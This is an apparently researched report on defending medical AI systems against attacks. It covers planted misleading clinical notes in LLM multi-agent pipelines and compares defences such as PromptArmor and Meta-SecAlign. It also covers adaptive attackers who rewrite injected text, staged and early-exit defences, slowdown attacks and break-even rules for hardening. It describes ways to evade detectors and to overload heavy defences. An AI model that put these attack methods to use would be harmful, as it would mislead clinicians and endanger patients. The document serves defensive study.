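The checks use about 8,000 tokens, or word fragments, per MedQA record. Sakib and colleagues put the price at about $2 per 1,000 records in October 2026, but they did not measure response time. The first step calls the model separately for each sentence, and these calls can run at the same time. The later steps must run one after another, and if the defence deletes anything, the whole system answers again. If MDAgents took 30 seconds to decide and the checks took 5, most records would take 35 seconds and records with a deletion would take 65.

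On records without planted text, the defence intervened in about 1% of cases and changed 0.2% of correct answers. It would probably have more to check in hospital records, because they are longer and contain many clinicians' judgements. If an exam question has 10 sentences and a hospital record has 500, the checks could cost up to 50 times as much, or about $100 per 1,000 records. Many more records would also reach the third step.

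Losing true advice is a more serious drawback of the defence than a few extra cents or seconds. To measure this loss, Sakib and colleagues added notes written in the style of the planted ones but supporting the correct answer. With such a note, MDAgents with Qwen scored 98.1% on MedQA, 8.8 points higher than without it. The defence reduced that score to 92.6%, leaving 3.3 points of the gain. On the hardest part of MedMisBench, accuracy was 37% without a note, 83% with a true note and 52% with both a true note and the defence.

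The checker can confirm a claim only if the model learned it in training or can work it out from the findings. Of the true notes whose deletion led to a wrong answer, 92% concerned questions that the system also got wrong without the note. In a hospital, the checker might similarly delete a specialist's correct opinion on a rare disease, which is the kind of advice a general model needs.

Sakib and colleagues also removed one step at a time to see what each contributed. The first, second and fourth columns below are for MDAgents with Qwen on 100 MedQA questions, with attack success averaged over two attacks. The third column is for a single Qwen model on 50 of the hardest MedMisBench questions.

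| Version | Attack success | Accuracy with a true note, MedQA | Accuracy with a true note, hardest questions | Records answered again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full defence | 10% | 95% | 52% | 29% |
| No separation of findings from judgements | 26% | 98% | 64% | 15% |
| No test of whether a judgement bears on the answer | 12% | 94% | 52% | 56% |
| All judgements deleted, without checking | 5% | 92% | 40% | 51% |

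Without the first step, planted text can serve as evidence for itself, so more attacks succeed, but the system also keeps more true notes. Deleting every judgement protects best against attacks but loses the most true notes. The second step avoids these trade-offs. It roughly halves the number of records the system has to answer again, and the small differences in attack success and accuracy could easily be due to chance.

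### What the alternatives cost

The other defences differ in what they change. An added warning tells the model that the data may contain instructions. PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel flag suspicious records, while PromptArmor uses a language model to find and delete injected text. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in its data. These are the MedQA results for MDAgents:

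| Defence | Attack success, Qwen | Clean accuracy, Qwen | Attack success, Llama | Clean accuracy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 89.3% | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| Added warning | 18.7% | 90.5% | 61.1% | 78.8% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 18.7% | 89.3% | 36.3% | 81.4% |
| DataSentinel | 18.3% | 89.3% | 37.0% | 81.4% |
| PromptArmor | 15.0% | 90.7% | 23.9% | 80.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Not tested | Not tested | 54.7% | 61.9% |
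| Checking judgements | 3.7% | 89.0% | 7.4% | 81.2% |

Meta-SecAlign reduced accuracy the most. In 1,000 cases without planted claims, MDAgents would give about 195 more wrong answers with it than with ordinary Llama, and more than half of the attacks would still succeed. The loss was much smaller when the model worked alone, with accuracy in the absence of planted claims falling from 83.2% to 76.5%. This is possibly because agents have to act on text from other agents, which a model trained to ignore instructions in its input may handle badly. Sakib and colleagues did not test this explanation.

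The two detectors do not appear to reduce accuracy, but the system gives no answer for any record they flag. PromptGuard 2 stopped both attacks that gave orders and none of the six that tried to persuade, so about a quarter of the attacked records went unanswered. Someone who only wanted to disable the system could therefore plant an obvious order. The clinician would at least know that something was wrong, and could read the record without the system's help.

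The added warning needs almost no extra computing. It helped with Qwen, but with Llama it did not help against the attacks and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. A hospital would have to test it on its own model before relying on it.

PromptArmor was the strongest alternative overall, and it was better at finding plain orders than the new check on judgements. Against the attack that combined several kinds of order, MDAgents with Llama gave the attacker's answer in 2.3% of cases with PromptArmor and 14.3% with the check. When the planted note cited expert consensus, the rates were 43.5% with PromptArmor and 5.6% with the check. Running both defences might therefore work better than either alone, but it would add another model call, and Sakib and colleagues did not test the combination.

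### Attackers who learn from the answers

Sakib and colleagues also tested the defence against attackers who know how it works. They designed one attack against each of its first three steps. One of these attacks, for example, presents a recommendation as a finding. On 100 MedQA questions, the attacks succeeded in 3–14% of cases with the defence and 19–52% without it.

Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker could retry. Another language model read the system's final answer, rewrote the planted text and tried again, up to five times. It succeeded in 27–35% of cases with the defence and 54–84% without it. The defence still prevented many attacks, but the remaining success rate is a serious problem for a system that recommends treatment.

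Extra attempts may explain part of this. One of the two starting passages succeeded in 4.4% of cases when the attacker could use it once against MDAgents. At that rate, at least one of six independent attempts would succeed about 24% of the time, close to the 27% that the rewriting attacker achieved from the same starting point. The comparison is rough because real attempts are not independent. Limiting how often someone can submit altered versions of the same record should help, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who practises on their own copy of a public model.

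One attacker could rewrite its text and others knew about the defence, but none had both advantages. An attacker with both would probably succeed more often.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Many newer models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much. Sakib and colleagues switched reasoning off in Qwen, so their results don't show whether it would have helped. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested reasoning with a clinician's honest mistakes as the misleading text. They gave models 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, along with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses that left out the correct one, and ran each case 20 times.

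The clinician's list reduced GPT-5's accuracy less as the model reasoned longer. Without reasoning, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis 10.4 percentage points less often when given the list. The loss fell to 5.5 points at the minimal reasoning setting, 4.4 at low, 2.8 at medium and 1.7 at high. For Qwen3, the loss was 11.7 points in the standard version and 3.9 in a separate reasoning version.

The other families showed no such pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points, with no consistent benefit from more reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.5 did worse with a small amount of reasoning than with none. Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing at either setting. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro was far less resistant to the planted claims in MedMisBench, abandoning 65.0% of its correct answers at its high reasoning setting, compared with 36.1% for GPT-5.4 at medium. A list that omits the right diagnosis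 is a much milder test than a sentence arguing for a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that more reasoning protects some models but not others.

Reasoning also made GPT-5 less likely to change its diagnosis when a clinician disagreed, whether or not the diagnosis was correct. When the clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 kept its correct one in 54.3% of cases without reasoning and 93.8% with more reasoning. When GPT-5 was wrong and the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, it changed its answer in 86.4% of cases without reasoning and 26.3% with more reasoning.

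Whether GPT-5 does better with or without reasoning therefore depends on how often the clinician is right. At these rates, when the two disagree and one of them has the correct diagnosis, GPT-5 ends up with that diagnosis more often without reasoning if the clinician is right more than about 40% of the time. This comparison leaves out that reasoning makes GPT-5 right more often to begin with, so the clinician would have fewer mistakes to correct.

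Lopez and colleagues did not measure response time, but they recorded GPT-5's price as $10 per million output tokens in January 2026. At that price, 5,000 extra tokens of reasoning would cost 5 cents per case. If the model wrote 100 tokens a second, they would also add 50 seconds. A doctor might accept that for a difficult diagnosis but not for every routine question.

Their comparison of resistance with price uses the average cost per token, which hides much of this difference. Suppose a case needs 2,000 input tokens at $1.25 per million, output tokens cost $10 per million, and reasoning raises the output from 1,000 tokens to 6,000. The average price per token less than doubles, but the price per case becomes five times as high. A more expensive model is not necessarily more resistant. GPT-4o was in the middle of the price range and had the largest loss, 29.8 points.

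Lopez and colleagues also used the extra computing to run each case 20 times, keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the answers. This filter reduced the average share of the clinician's potentially fatal suggestions, as judged by expert raters, that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. It kept 73.1% of an expert's helpful suggestions and removed 20.5%. The models had never repeated the rest.

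Those figures overstate the benefit, because the 32.1% counts every suggestion that appeared in at least one of the 20 answers. A clinician who asked only once would have a 10% chance of seeing a suggestion that appeared in two of the 20. The filter also needs 20 times as much computing, although a hospital could run the 20 requests at the same time and wait little longer than for one. The filter cannot remove a harmful suggestion that the model repeats in most of its answers, and GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal suggestions after filtering.

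## Defences that do more work only when an input looks suspicious

Running a language model 20 times on every case takes 20 times the computing, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. An adaptive defence avoids this by adjusting its strength or computing effort to the input or the assessed threat. At best, nearly all patients get the speed and accuracy of an undefended model, and only the few inputs that look suspicious get the computing-intensive protection.

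Attackers can exploit such a system by making an altered input look ordinary, so that it skips the protection, or by making many inputs look suspicious, so that the system slows down. The evidence comes from experiments on recorded data, mostly everyday images and Windows programs. Only one of the main experiments below used patient data.

### The average time of a staged defence

A staged defence runs a quick model and a screening detector on every input, and a heavy defence only on the inputs that the detector flags:

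average time = model time + screening time + share flagged × time of the heavy defence

Suppose the model takes 11 ms, as MobileNetV3 did for one blood cell, and the detector takes 2 ms. Suppose also that the heavy defence takes 1,000 ms, roughly what randomised smoothing with 100 noisy copies would need on the same processor. If the detector flags 1% of inputs, the average time per input is 11 + 2 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 23 ms. Running the heavy defence on every input, with no detector, would take 1,011 ms per input.

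If an attacker gets half of the inputs flagged, the average time per input rises to 513 ms. A single processor that receives 10 inputs a second then gets more than five seconds of work every second. After one minute, 600 inputs have arrived, the processor has finished about 117, and the newest input has to wait more than four minutes. The queue keeps growing as long as the attack lasts.

In this example, the processor falls behind once the detector flags more than 8.7% of inputs. An attacker can cause this by supplying only about 8% of all inputs, if the detector flags all of the attacker's inputs and 1% of honest ones.

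Few clinics receive 10 images a second. A clinic that takes 500 a day would hardly notice an extra second of computing time on half of them. The share of images flagged matters much more if the heavy defence is human review. If a radiologist spends five minutes on each flagged image, flagging 1% creates 25 minutes of work a day, and flagging 50% creates almost 21 hours.

### Routing flagged inputs to a heavier defence

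Routing is the simplest adaptive design, and the check on planted clinical judgements uses a version of it. The detector scores each input, and the system keeps the quick model's answer unless the score is above a threshold, in which case the heavy defence produces a new answer.

Suppose the quick model is right on 95% of clean inputs and 0% of attacked ones, while the heavy defence is right on 85% of clean inputs and 70% of attacked ones. If the detector flags 1% of clean inputs and 90% of attacked ones, and the heavy defence does equally well on flagged and unflagged inputs, the combined system is right on 94.9% of clean inputs and 63% of attacked ones, close to the quick model's 95% and the heavy defence's 70%. But if a better-informed attacker reduces the share of attacked inputs flagged to 20%, accuracy on attacked inputs falls to 14%.

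The most detailed measurements of routing come from another field, malware detection, where software has to judge millions of files a day. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, describe a system that works as follows:

1. The classifier judges each file 10 times, each time with a different random part of the network switched off. The variance of the 10 answers measures its uncertainty.
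2. If the uncertainty is low, the classifier's answer stands.
3. If it is high, a second model examines simpler properties of the file, such as how often each byte value occurs. The system averages the two models' answers and gives the second model more weight as uncertainty rises.
4. The system also rounds the input more coarsely as uncertainty rises, from 8 bits per value down to 4.

They tested it on 200,000 Windows files. Attack success is the share of altered files that escaped detection, averaged over several attacks.

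| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Stated computing per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 72.3% | 1× |
| Rounding every input | 90.9% | 58.2% | 1.3× |
| Routing and rounding by uncertainty | 91.0% | 34.4% | 1.76× |
| Smoothing over chunks of the file | 89.3% | 43.3% | 4× |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 28.6% | 10× |

The median response time rose from 12 to 21 ms, and the slowest 1% of responses took at least 76 ms instead of 45. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi say earlier defences need 4 to 22 times the resources of an undefended model, although their own table includes one below that range.

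The comparison with adversarial training is misleading. The researchers assume it needs 10 times the computing at every prediction, but elsewhere they give 8–12 times as the figure for training, and it adds nothing to prediction time. With this error corrected, adversarial training would be faster than routing and harder to attack in this experiment. The speed measurements also leave out the time a real system would need to extract features from the files, because the researchers had done this in advance.

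Using uncertainty to flag suspicious inputs is also risky. The medical image models that Finlayson and colleagues attacked were fully confident in their wrong answers. Variation between repeated answers is a different measure of uncertainty, but an attacker can try to keep that low too. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi tested a defence-aware attack, which succeeded 31.5% of the time. The ordinary attacks did at least as well (31–37%), so this test was probably too weak.

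### What filtering does to robustness

*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) studies a three-stage pipeline. The first stage takes hundredths of a second to compare a file with lists of known malware and known safe programs. In the second, a model takes about 0.26 seconds to examine the file without running it. The third takes about 8.1 seconds to run the file in an emulator and analyse its behaviour.

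In the standard version, only a verdict of "malicious" stops a file early, so safe programs that aren't on the list go through all three stages. The average time was at least four seconds, which fits the formula because about half of the test files reached the emulator and half of 8.1 seconds is just over four.

Ponte and colleagues then let the second stage clear files as well. The system accepted that stage's result when the estimated probability of malware was very low or very high, and sent only the remaining files to the emulator. This made the system about 10 times faster with little loss of accuracy. The fastest version to train still detected about 96% of malware and wrongly flagged about 1% of safe programs.

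The filtered versions were less robust than the standard version. With the widest filter, an attacker only had to push the second stage's estimate below 3.7% to avoid the emulator, whereas in the standard version a file that fooled the second stage still had to get past the third. The best filtered versions used mid-range thresholds, and robustness did not rise or fall steadily with the threshold.

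Ponte and colleagues also tried training the third stage only on the files the earlier stages had passed on. This cut its training set from 67,611 reports to as few as 3,373 and saved many hours of emulation. But with the smallest set, the third stage stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. A hospital that trained its heavy defence only on flagged scans could have the same problem, because the defence would have seen so few examples.

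The attacks also lengthened the response time, even when the system eventually caught them. Altered files were larger, so the second stage took longer to read them, and those that got past it went to the emulator. A file that reaches the emulator takes about 30 times as long as one the second stage settles. The attacks were designed to escape detection, so the delay was a side effect. Ponte and colleagues leave attacks that deliberately overload the emulator to future work.

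### Mixing a standard and a robust model

Routing gives each input to one model or the other. In Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, both models answer and the system averages their probabilities:

mixed answer = (1 − α) × standard model + α × robust model

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. A small mixing network, based on an earlier detector design, processes each input and raises α if the input looks attacked. Despite its name, adaptive smoothing doesn't need many noisy copies of the input.

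Even a fixed weight can work, as long as the robust model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses. On a clean image, the standard model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 98%, while the robust model gives it 40% and so gets it wrong. On an attacked image, the standard model gives the correct diagnosis 2% and the robust model gives it 90%. If the robust model has a weight of α = 0.6, the mixed probability of the correct diagnosis is 63% on the clean image and 55% on the attacked one. Both are above 50%, so both answers are right.

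If the robust model's confidence on the attacked image were only 55%, no fixed weight would work for both images, because the weight would have to be below 0.83 for the clean image and above 0.90 for the attacked one. A mixing network that can tell the images apart could use 0.5 for the clean image and 0.95 for the attacked one.

On CIFAR-100, the mixed system correctly classified 85.21% of clean images and 38.72% of images under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 10 percentage points higher than that of any model then listed on RobustBench. Compared with the most robust CIFAR-100 model in Bunzel's later list, it was about six percentage points less accurate under attack but ten points more accurate on clean images.

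Attackers had already fooled the earlier detector by targeting it and the classifier together, so Bai and colleagues trained their mixing network on attacks designed against the whole system. They found that it resisted the types of attack used in its training, but acknowledge that nobody knows how varied the training attacks need to be.

Adaptive smoothing changes the weight given to each model, but it runs both models on every input. If each model takes 11 ms and the mixing network takes 2 ms, every prediction takes 24 ms, or less if the models run in parallel. This is about double the time of one model, but an attacker can't increase it by making inputs look suspicious. A hospital could also raise α during a suspected attack without retraining, whereas changing β in TRADES means training a new model.

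### Networks that stop early on easy inputs

An early-exit network uses less computation on easy inputs. In *Triple Wins*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) added small output layers, or exits, partway through ordinary image networks. At each exit, the network calculates the entropy of its answer as a measure of uncertainty. If the entropy is below a threshold, the network returns that answer and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise, it continues to the next exit.

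Several exits give an attacker several targets. An image that fools the last exit may not fool the first, so Hu and colleagues considered three kinds of attack:

- A single attack tries to fool one exit.
- An average attack raises the average loss over all exits.
- A max-average attack makes one altered image for each exit, then keeps the one that does the most damage to all exits on average.

Every exit was trained on both clean and attacked images, and the choice of training attack affected robustness. On MNIST digits, a network trained only against attacks on its last exit had 60.50% accuracy when the attacker targeted the first exit. Training against max-average attacks raised this to 98.52%.

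The network trained against max-average attacks had a clean accuracy of 99.52%, compared with 99.49% for an adversarially trained network without early exits. It was also more robust than that network, whose robust accuracy was 96.31%, and used 34.3% fewer multiplications. On CIFAR-10, the comparison networks had clean accuracies of about 84% and robust accuracies of 42% and 47%. Hu and colleagues report that early exits can improve on such networks while saving over 30% of the computation.

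These savings are measured in multiplications, and as in the malaria audit, a third less arithmetic may not mean a third less running time. MNIST is also an unusually easy test of robustness.

### Settings that follow the patient's risk

*Risk-Aware Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2025) describes MedGuard-FL, a system for monitoring patients at home. It adjusts to how ill the patient is, whereas the previous designs adjust to how suspicious an input looks. In federated learning, each hospital trains a model on its own patients' records and shares the model's updates or outputs instead of the records.

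MedGuard-FL first uses NEWS2, a standard hospital score based on vital signs, to classify the patient as stable, critical or an emergency. It also uses the patient's medical history to rate their long-term risk. These two ratings determine how strictly it screens new data and how much random noise it adds to protect privacy.

Part of the screening measures how far a value lies from the median, in units of the usual spread. It flags values more than 2.0 units away for stable patients, 2.5 for critical patients and 3.0 in an emergency. If genuine readings followed a normal distribution, this test would flag about 4.6% of them for a stable patient, 1.2% for a critical patient and 0.3% in an emergency. The looser limits are meant to avoid false alarms and delays when a patient needs help quickly.

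Attackers could exploit this, because the system works out the patient's status from the same vital signs it screens. An attacker who raised a stable patient's reported heart rate and breathing rate far enough could make the system classify the patient as an emergency, which would loosen the limit from 2.0 to 3.0. A safer system would take the patient's status from a source that the attacker can't alter, such as a nurse's assessment.

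The researchers tested MedGuard-FL on intensive-care records against three kinds of poisoning attack. Each test used 102 packets of data, 10 of them malicious, and the system rejected all 10 every time. With so few malicious packets per test, its long-run miss rate could still be as high as a quarter. The researchers had also tuned the detectors for a share of malicious data close to 10%, which is about the share in the tests. They did not test evasion attacks, so they report no robust accuracy in the sense used for the image models.

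The system with the adaptive defence was about 83% accurate under attack, compared with 87% for the unsecured system without an attack. The paper describes this as no loss of clinical performance, but it means about 40 more wrong classifications per 1,000. A version with fixed security settings scored 93%. This is hard to explain, because noise and filtering should not make a model six points more accurate than the unsecured system.

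Screening took about 0.3 seconds per batch. A full round of training took 36–38 seconds, which was 0.3–0.9 seconds longer than with fixed settings. The unsecured system took about twice as long as either, but only because the researchers included data preparation in its time and not in the other two.

The paper is also inconsistent about privacy. According to the text, stable patients get the strongest privacy protection and emergency patients get less, so that noise doesn't obscure urgent signs. But the formula gives stable patients the weakest protection. A hospital would need to find out which is correct before it could build the system.

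### Paying once in training or at every prediction

Adaptive defences do their extra computation at prediction time, whereas adversarial training does it in advance. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) compared the two approaches using Bayesian neural networks, which learn a range of plausible weights instead of a single set.

The training defence trains the network on a random mixture of noisy and attacked inputs. The prediction defence does not change training. Instead, it estimates what each input looked like before any attack. It compares the input with 100 stored training examples and estimates how likely an attacker would be to turn each example into the input received. The examples that best explain the input count most towards the answer. The system repeats this with five sets of plausible weights.

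These are the times in milliseconds on one graphics processor:

| Data | Training step, ordinary | Training step, hardened | Prediction, ordinary | Prediction, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST images | 2.48 | 4.69 | 1.60 | 2,470 |
| Wine quality (short rows of measurements) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 3.39 |

Defending one image prediction adds about as much time as hardening 1,100 training steps. Hardening 100,000 steps would add less than four minutes, and the prediction defence would add the same amount after about 90 images. Hardened training appears slightly faster than ordinary training on the wine data only because Arce and colleagues had optimised its code more thoroughly.

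On images, the slow prediction defence was more robust than the training defence. Under a 50-step PGD attack, accuracy was 81% with the prediction defence, 70% with the training defence and 6% with neither. On clean images, however, the prediction defence lowered accuracy from 96% to 89%, while accuracy was 97% with the training defence.

The 81% accuracy with the prediction defence may be too optimistic. Increasing the attack from one step to 50 lowered accuracy from 86% to 70% with the training defence, but only from 83% to 81% with the prediction defence. Such a small drop can be a sign of gradient masking. If that is the cause, an attack that takes the defence into account would lower accuracy further.

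Running the prediction defence only on suspicious images could make it fast enough to use. If a detector flagged 1% of images, the average time on MNIST would be about 26 ms plus screening time. For short rows of measurements, such as a patient's vital signs, a system could run the defence on every input, because 3.39 ms is hardly noticeable. But on the wine data, the best training defence had a smaller average error than the prediction defence, both on clean inputs (0.79 against 1.11) and under the most damaging attack (0.96 against 1.08), so there was little reason to spend extra time on every prediction.

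### When extra computing buys robustness

A heavy defence is useful only if it gives better answers on attacked inputs than the quick model does. For models that reason in text about images, this seems to depend on whether the model has already been hardened against attacks. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) starts from the earlier finding that longer reasoning helped a language model resist many text attacks but did much less against altered images. On one image set, attacks on an OpenAI model succeeded 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time with the longest reasoning.

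Reasoning may help when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. If the model can't interpret an altered image, it can't follow an instruction about that image, however long it reasons.

To test this, the researchers used three related models with little, moderate and extensive adversarial training. The models had to describe a photograph with an insulting message written on it. The attacker changed pixel values by up to 16/255 to try to make them repeat the message. In half of the tests, the prompt included an instruction to ignore any writing in the image. The figures show the attacker's loss after 300 attack steps, which is higher when the model is less likely to repeat the message.

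| Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Moderate | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the most robust model. These are averages of just two runs, but other experiments in the paper suggest the same thing. When McDonald and colleagues gave a newer reasoning model more time, it became only slightly more robust. After they hardened the part of the model that reads images, extra reasoning helped significantly. Less robust models also benefited from extra computation when the attacker could make only small changes.

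None of these tests used medical images, but they suggest that asking the same unhardened model to reason longer about a suspicious X-ray would be a poor second stage of defence. The second stage should be a hardened model, a different source of information or a person. Longer reasoning may be more useful for text, since GPT-5 was less affected by a clinician's misleading list of diagnoses when it reasoned longer, even without special hardening for that task.

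### Attacks that slow a system down

A slowdown attack changes an input so that the system takes longer to answer, whether or not the answer is right. Against an early-exit network, the attacker tries to keep the confidence at every exit too low for the network to stop there, so that the input passes through all the layers.

*A Panda?* (2020) tested such attacks on image networks, where they removed 90–100% of the benefit of early exits. A more constrained version removed 5–45%. The delay was worst when a small device ran the first layers and sent difficult inputs to a remote server. Response time then rose to 1.5–5 times normal, because inputs that would have stopped on the device had to travel over the network.

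Ordinary evasion attacks on these image networks did not make inputs continue past the early exits. Hu and colleagues trained their networks against three attacks, all designed to cause wrong answers, so there is little reason to expect this training to protect against attacks designed to cause delay.

Early-exit language models are also vulnerable. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that one attack slowed them by up to five times, and that some ordinary attacks on text caused delays by accident. An attacker could also poison the training data so that the trained network rarely stops early. In one study the survey covers, adversarial training did not prevent slowdowns, but cleaning the text first, for instance by having a conversational model rewrite it, worked comparatively well. Rewriting every input could, however, take more time than the early exits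 save.

The damage a slowdown attack can do depends on how much slower the worst case is than the average. An early-exit network that normally saves 34% of its computing can need at most about 1.5 times its usual amount, since the worst case is running the whole network. In the routing example, a flagged input takes 1,013 ms, 44 times the average of 23 ms. Adaptive smoothing always does the same amount of work, so an attack cannot slow it down. A hospital could therefore protect an early-exit network by buying enough computing power for the worst case, but doing the same for a routed system would cost almost as much as running the heavy defence on every input.

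### Do adaptive defences beat fixed ones?

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested a range of recent adaptive defences that carry out a fresh optimisation for each prediction. Under careful attack, none was significantly more robust than a fixed defence, so they did not offer the large gain in robustness that might make slower predictions acceptable. Some weakened the model they were meant to protect, while also making it slower.

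Their results may not apply to every defence that varies its effort or settings. Routing to a hardened model involves no optimisation at prediction time, and adaptive smoothing combines two fixed models so that attackers can still calculate gradients through them. The prediction defence tested by Arce and colleagues is closer to the type that failed, because it does a new calculation to recover each input. Croce and colleagues still consider adaptive defences promising and extended an existing checklist for testing defences to cover them.

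Ponte and colleagues' newer malware experiments raise a similar doubt about staged systems. The version without a filter was the most robust against almost every kind of attacker, and more aggressive filters made the system faster but less robust. Evaluations should therefore compare an adaptive system with two simpler ones, a hardened model that treats every input alike and a system that always runs the heavy defence. If the hardened model is nearly as robust as the adaptive system and no slower, the added complexity isn't worthwhile.

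### Time limits, fallbacks and audits

A time limit prevents flagged inputs from delaying the others. In the example with 10 inputs a second, screening and the quick model use 130 ms of every second, which leaves 870 ms for the heavy defence. The system could put flagged inputs in a separate queue for that time and process the rest immediately. Unflagged inputs would then still get an answer in about 13 ms, apart from any short wait while the heavy defence finishes a step. If half of the inputs were flagged, the heavy defence would be unable to process about four of the five flagged inputs arriving each second.

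Those inputs need a safe fallback other than the quick model's answer, because an attacker could overload the heavy defence and then send a harmful input that it would not check. The right fallback depends on the task. An insulin app could stop recommending doses and prompt the user to take a finger-prick test. A tuberculosis programme could send the person for a sputum test, and a ward monitor could alert a nurse to check the patient.

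People couldn't keep up with four referrals a second either, which would be more than 14,000 an hour. Limiting how many flagged inputs each device or account can submit would keep one compromised source from using up the shared capacity. Exceeding the limit should trigger an investigation instead of silently discarding data, since a faulty scanner or an unusually sick group of patients could exceed it too.

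Random audits can catch attacks that the detector never flags. If the system sends a random 1% of unflagged inputs to the heavy defence, an attacker can never be sure of avoiding it, and the average time rises from 23 ms to about 33 ms. The chance of auditing at least one altered input is 63% if there are 100 of them and 95% if there are 300. Audits are good at exposing a long campaign, such as repeated insurance fraud, but they would probably miss a single attack on one patient. An audit reveals an attack only if the heavy defence gives a different answer from the quick model.

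A defence-aware test of an adaptive system should include three attackers. One tries to cause a wrong answer without raising the alarm, another tries to fool the detector and the heavy defence together, and a third tries to make the system as slow as possible. The testers should report the slowest 1% of response times as well as the average, because the average can be 23 ms even when patients are queuing for a second opinion. They should also measure how many legitimate inputs the detector flags, since most alarms are likely to be false.

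## How much hardening a deployed system needs

Hardening a model is worthwhile when attacks are common or harmful enough to outweigh the mistakes and delays that hardening causes on honest inputs. A short calculation gives the share of inputs that attackers would have to alter to justify hardening, but nobody knows the real share for health prediction systems. Researchers disagree about whether most organisations should harden their models or protect them in other ways, and the law largely leaves the decision to developers. The measured accuracies below come from experiments on recorded data and exam questions, and the other worked examples use invented numbers.

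### The break-even rule

Suppose that hardening lowers clean accuracy by Δa and raises accuracy under attack by Δr, and that attackers alter a share q of all inputs. Hardening then causes (1 − q) · Δa extra errors per input and prevents q · Δr. It reduces the total only if q · Δr is larger than (1 − q) · Δa, which rearranges to

q > Δa / (Δa + Δr)

If hardening lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points on unaltered inputs and raised it by 50 points on altered ones, it would reduce total errors only if attackers altered more than 3/53 of inputs, or 5.7%. If they altered 20 inputs in 1,000, hardening would prevent 10 errors and cause about 29.

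This treats all errors as equally harmful, but an attacker chooses the inputs on which a mistake does the most damage or pays best. If an error caused by an attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, the rule becomes

q > Δa / (Δa + k · Δr)

With k = 10, the break-even share in the example falls to 3/503, or 0.6%. But k can also be below 1. An insurer that wrongly pays for a minor procedure loses some money, but an honest patient may be harmed far more if the hardened model misses their cancer. With k = 0.5, the break-even share rises to 10.7%.

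Finlayson and colleagues called this an ethical conundrum in 2018 and wanted developers to quantify the trade-off openly. The table quantifies it for two defences from earlier sections: adversarial training for electrocardiograms and the check on planted clinical judgements. For the check, the gain is the fall in attack success.

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy under attack gained | Break-even share, k = 1 | Break-even share, k = 10 |
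|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, single-lead recordings | 0.47 points | 50.53 points | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| Adversarial training, 12-lead recordings | 21.91 points | 8.29 points | 73% | 21% |
| Checking judgements, ordinary exam questions | 0.3 points | 23.1 points | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Checking judgements, questions with a true note | 5.5 points | 23.1 points | 19% | 2.3% |

In one study, the same training method has a break-even share of 0.9% on one kind of heart recording and 73% on the other, so a hospital can't rely on another product's figure. It also needs to know what its non-adversarial inputs look like, because the check on judgements reduces accuracy much more when records contain correct advice from colleagues.

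Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, derive a version of the rule for the case most favourable to hardening, in which every attack fools the ordinary model and the hardened model is as accurate under attack as it is on clean inputs. Hardening then improves overall accuracy only if it lowers clean accuracy by less than the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs attacked. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attackers alter 1% of inputs, the hardened model must be more than 94.05% accurate. Real hardened models do much worse under attack. If hardening raised accuracy under attack by 50 points, it could lower clean accuracy by only about 0.5 points, instead of 0.95, before overall accuracy fell.

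Raff and colleagues' formula implies that hardening helps most when the ordinary model is most accurate, because an attacker then has more correct answers to reverse. However, they claim that hardening helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate.

They then add the cost of hardening. If hardening adds D to the cost of each prediction, it pays only when an error costs more than D / (A · q − Δa), where A is the ordinary model's accuracy. Suppose hardening costs $100,000 and lowers accuracy by 0.5 points, with A and q as before. Over a million predictions, D is 10 cents, and hardening pays if an error costs more than about $22. Over 1,000 predictions, D is $100, and the threshold rises to about $22,000. A national screening programme could easily justify this expense, but a single clinic probably couldn't.

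### Adding the harm of delay

Delay affects honest and attacked inputs alike. If h is the average harm that extra waiting does per input, measured in ordinary errors, hardening is worthwhile when

q > (Δa + h) / (Δa + k · Δr)

with Δa and Δr written as fractions. Suppose that a detector holds back 2% of X-rays until a radiologist can read them, and that the hospital considers each wait a tenth as harmful as a wrong answer. Then h is 0.002, and the break-even share rises only from 5.7% to 6.0%. If the detector instead holds back 2% of the readings behind a ward alarm, and each delay is as harmful as an error, h is 0.02 and the share rises to 9.4%. Where h is larger than k · Δr, the delay does more harm than hardening could prevent even if every input were attacked.

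### An attacked share that nobody has measured

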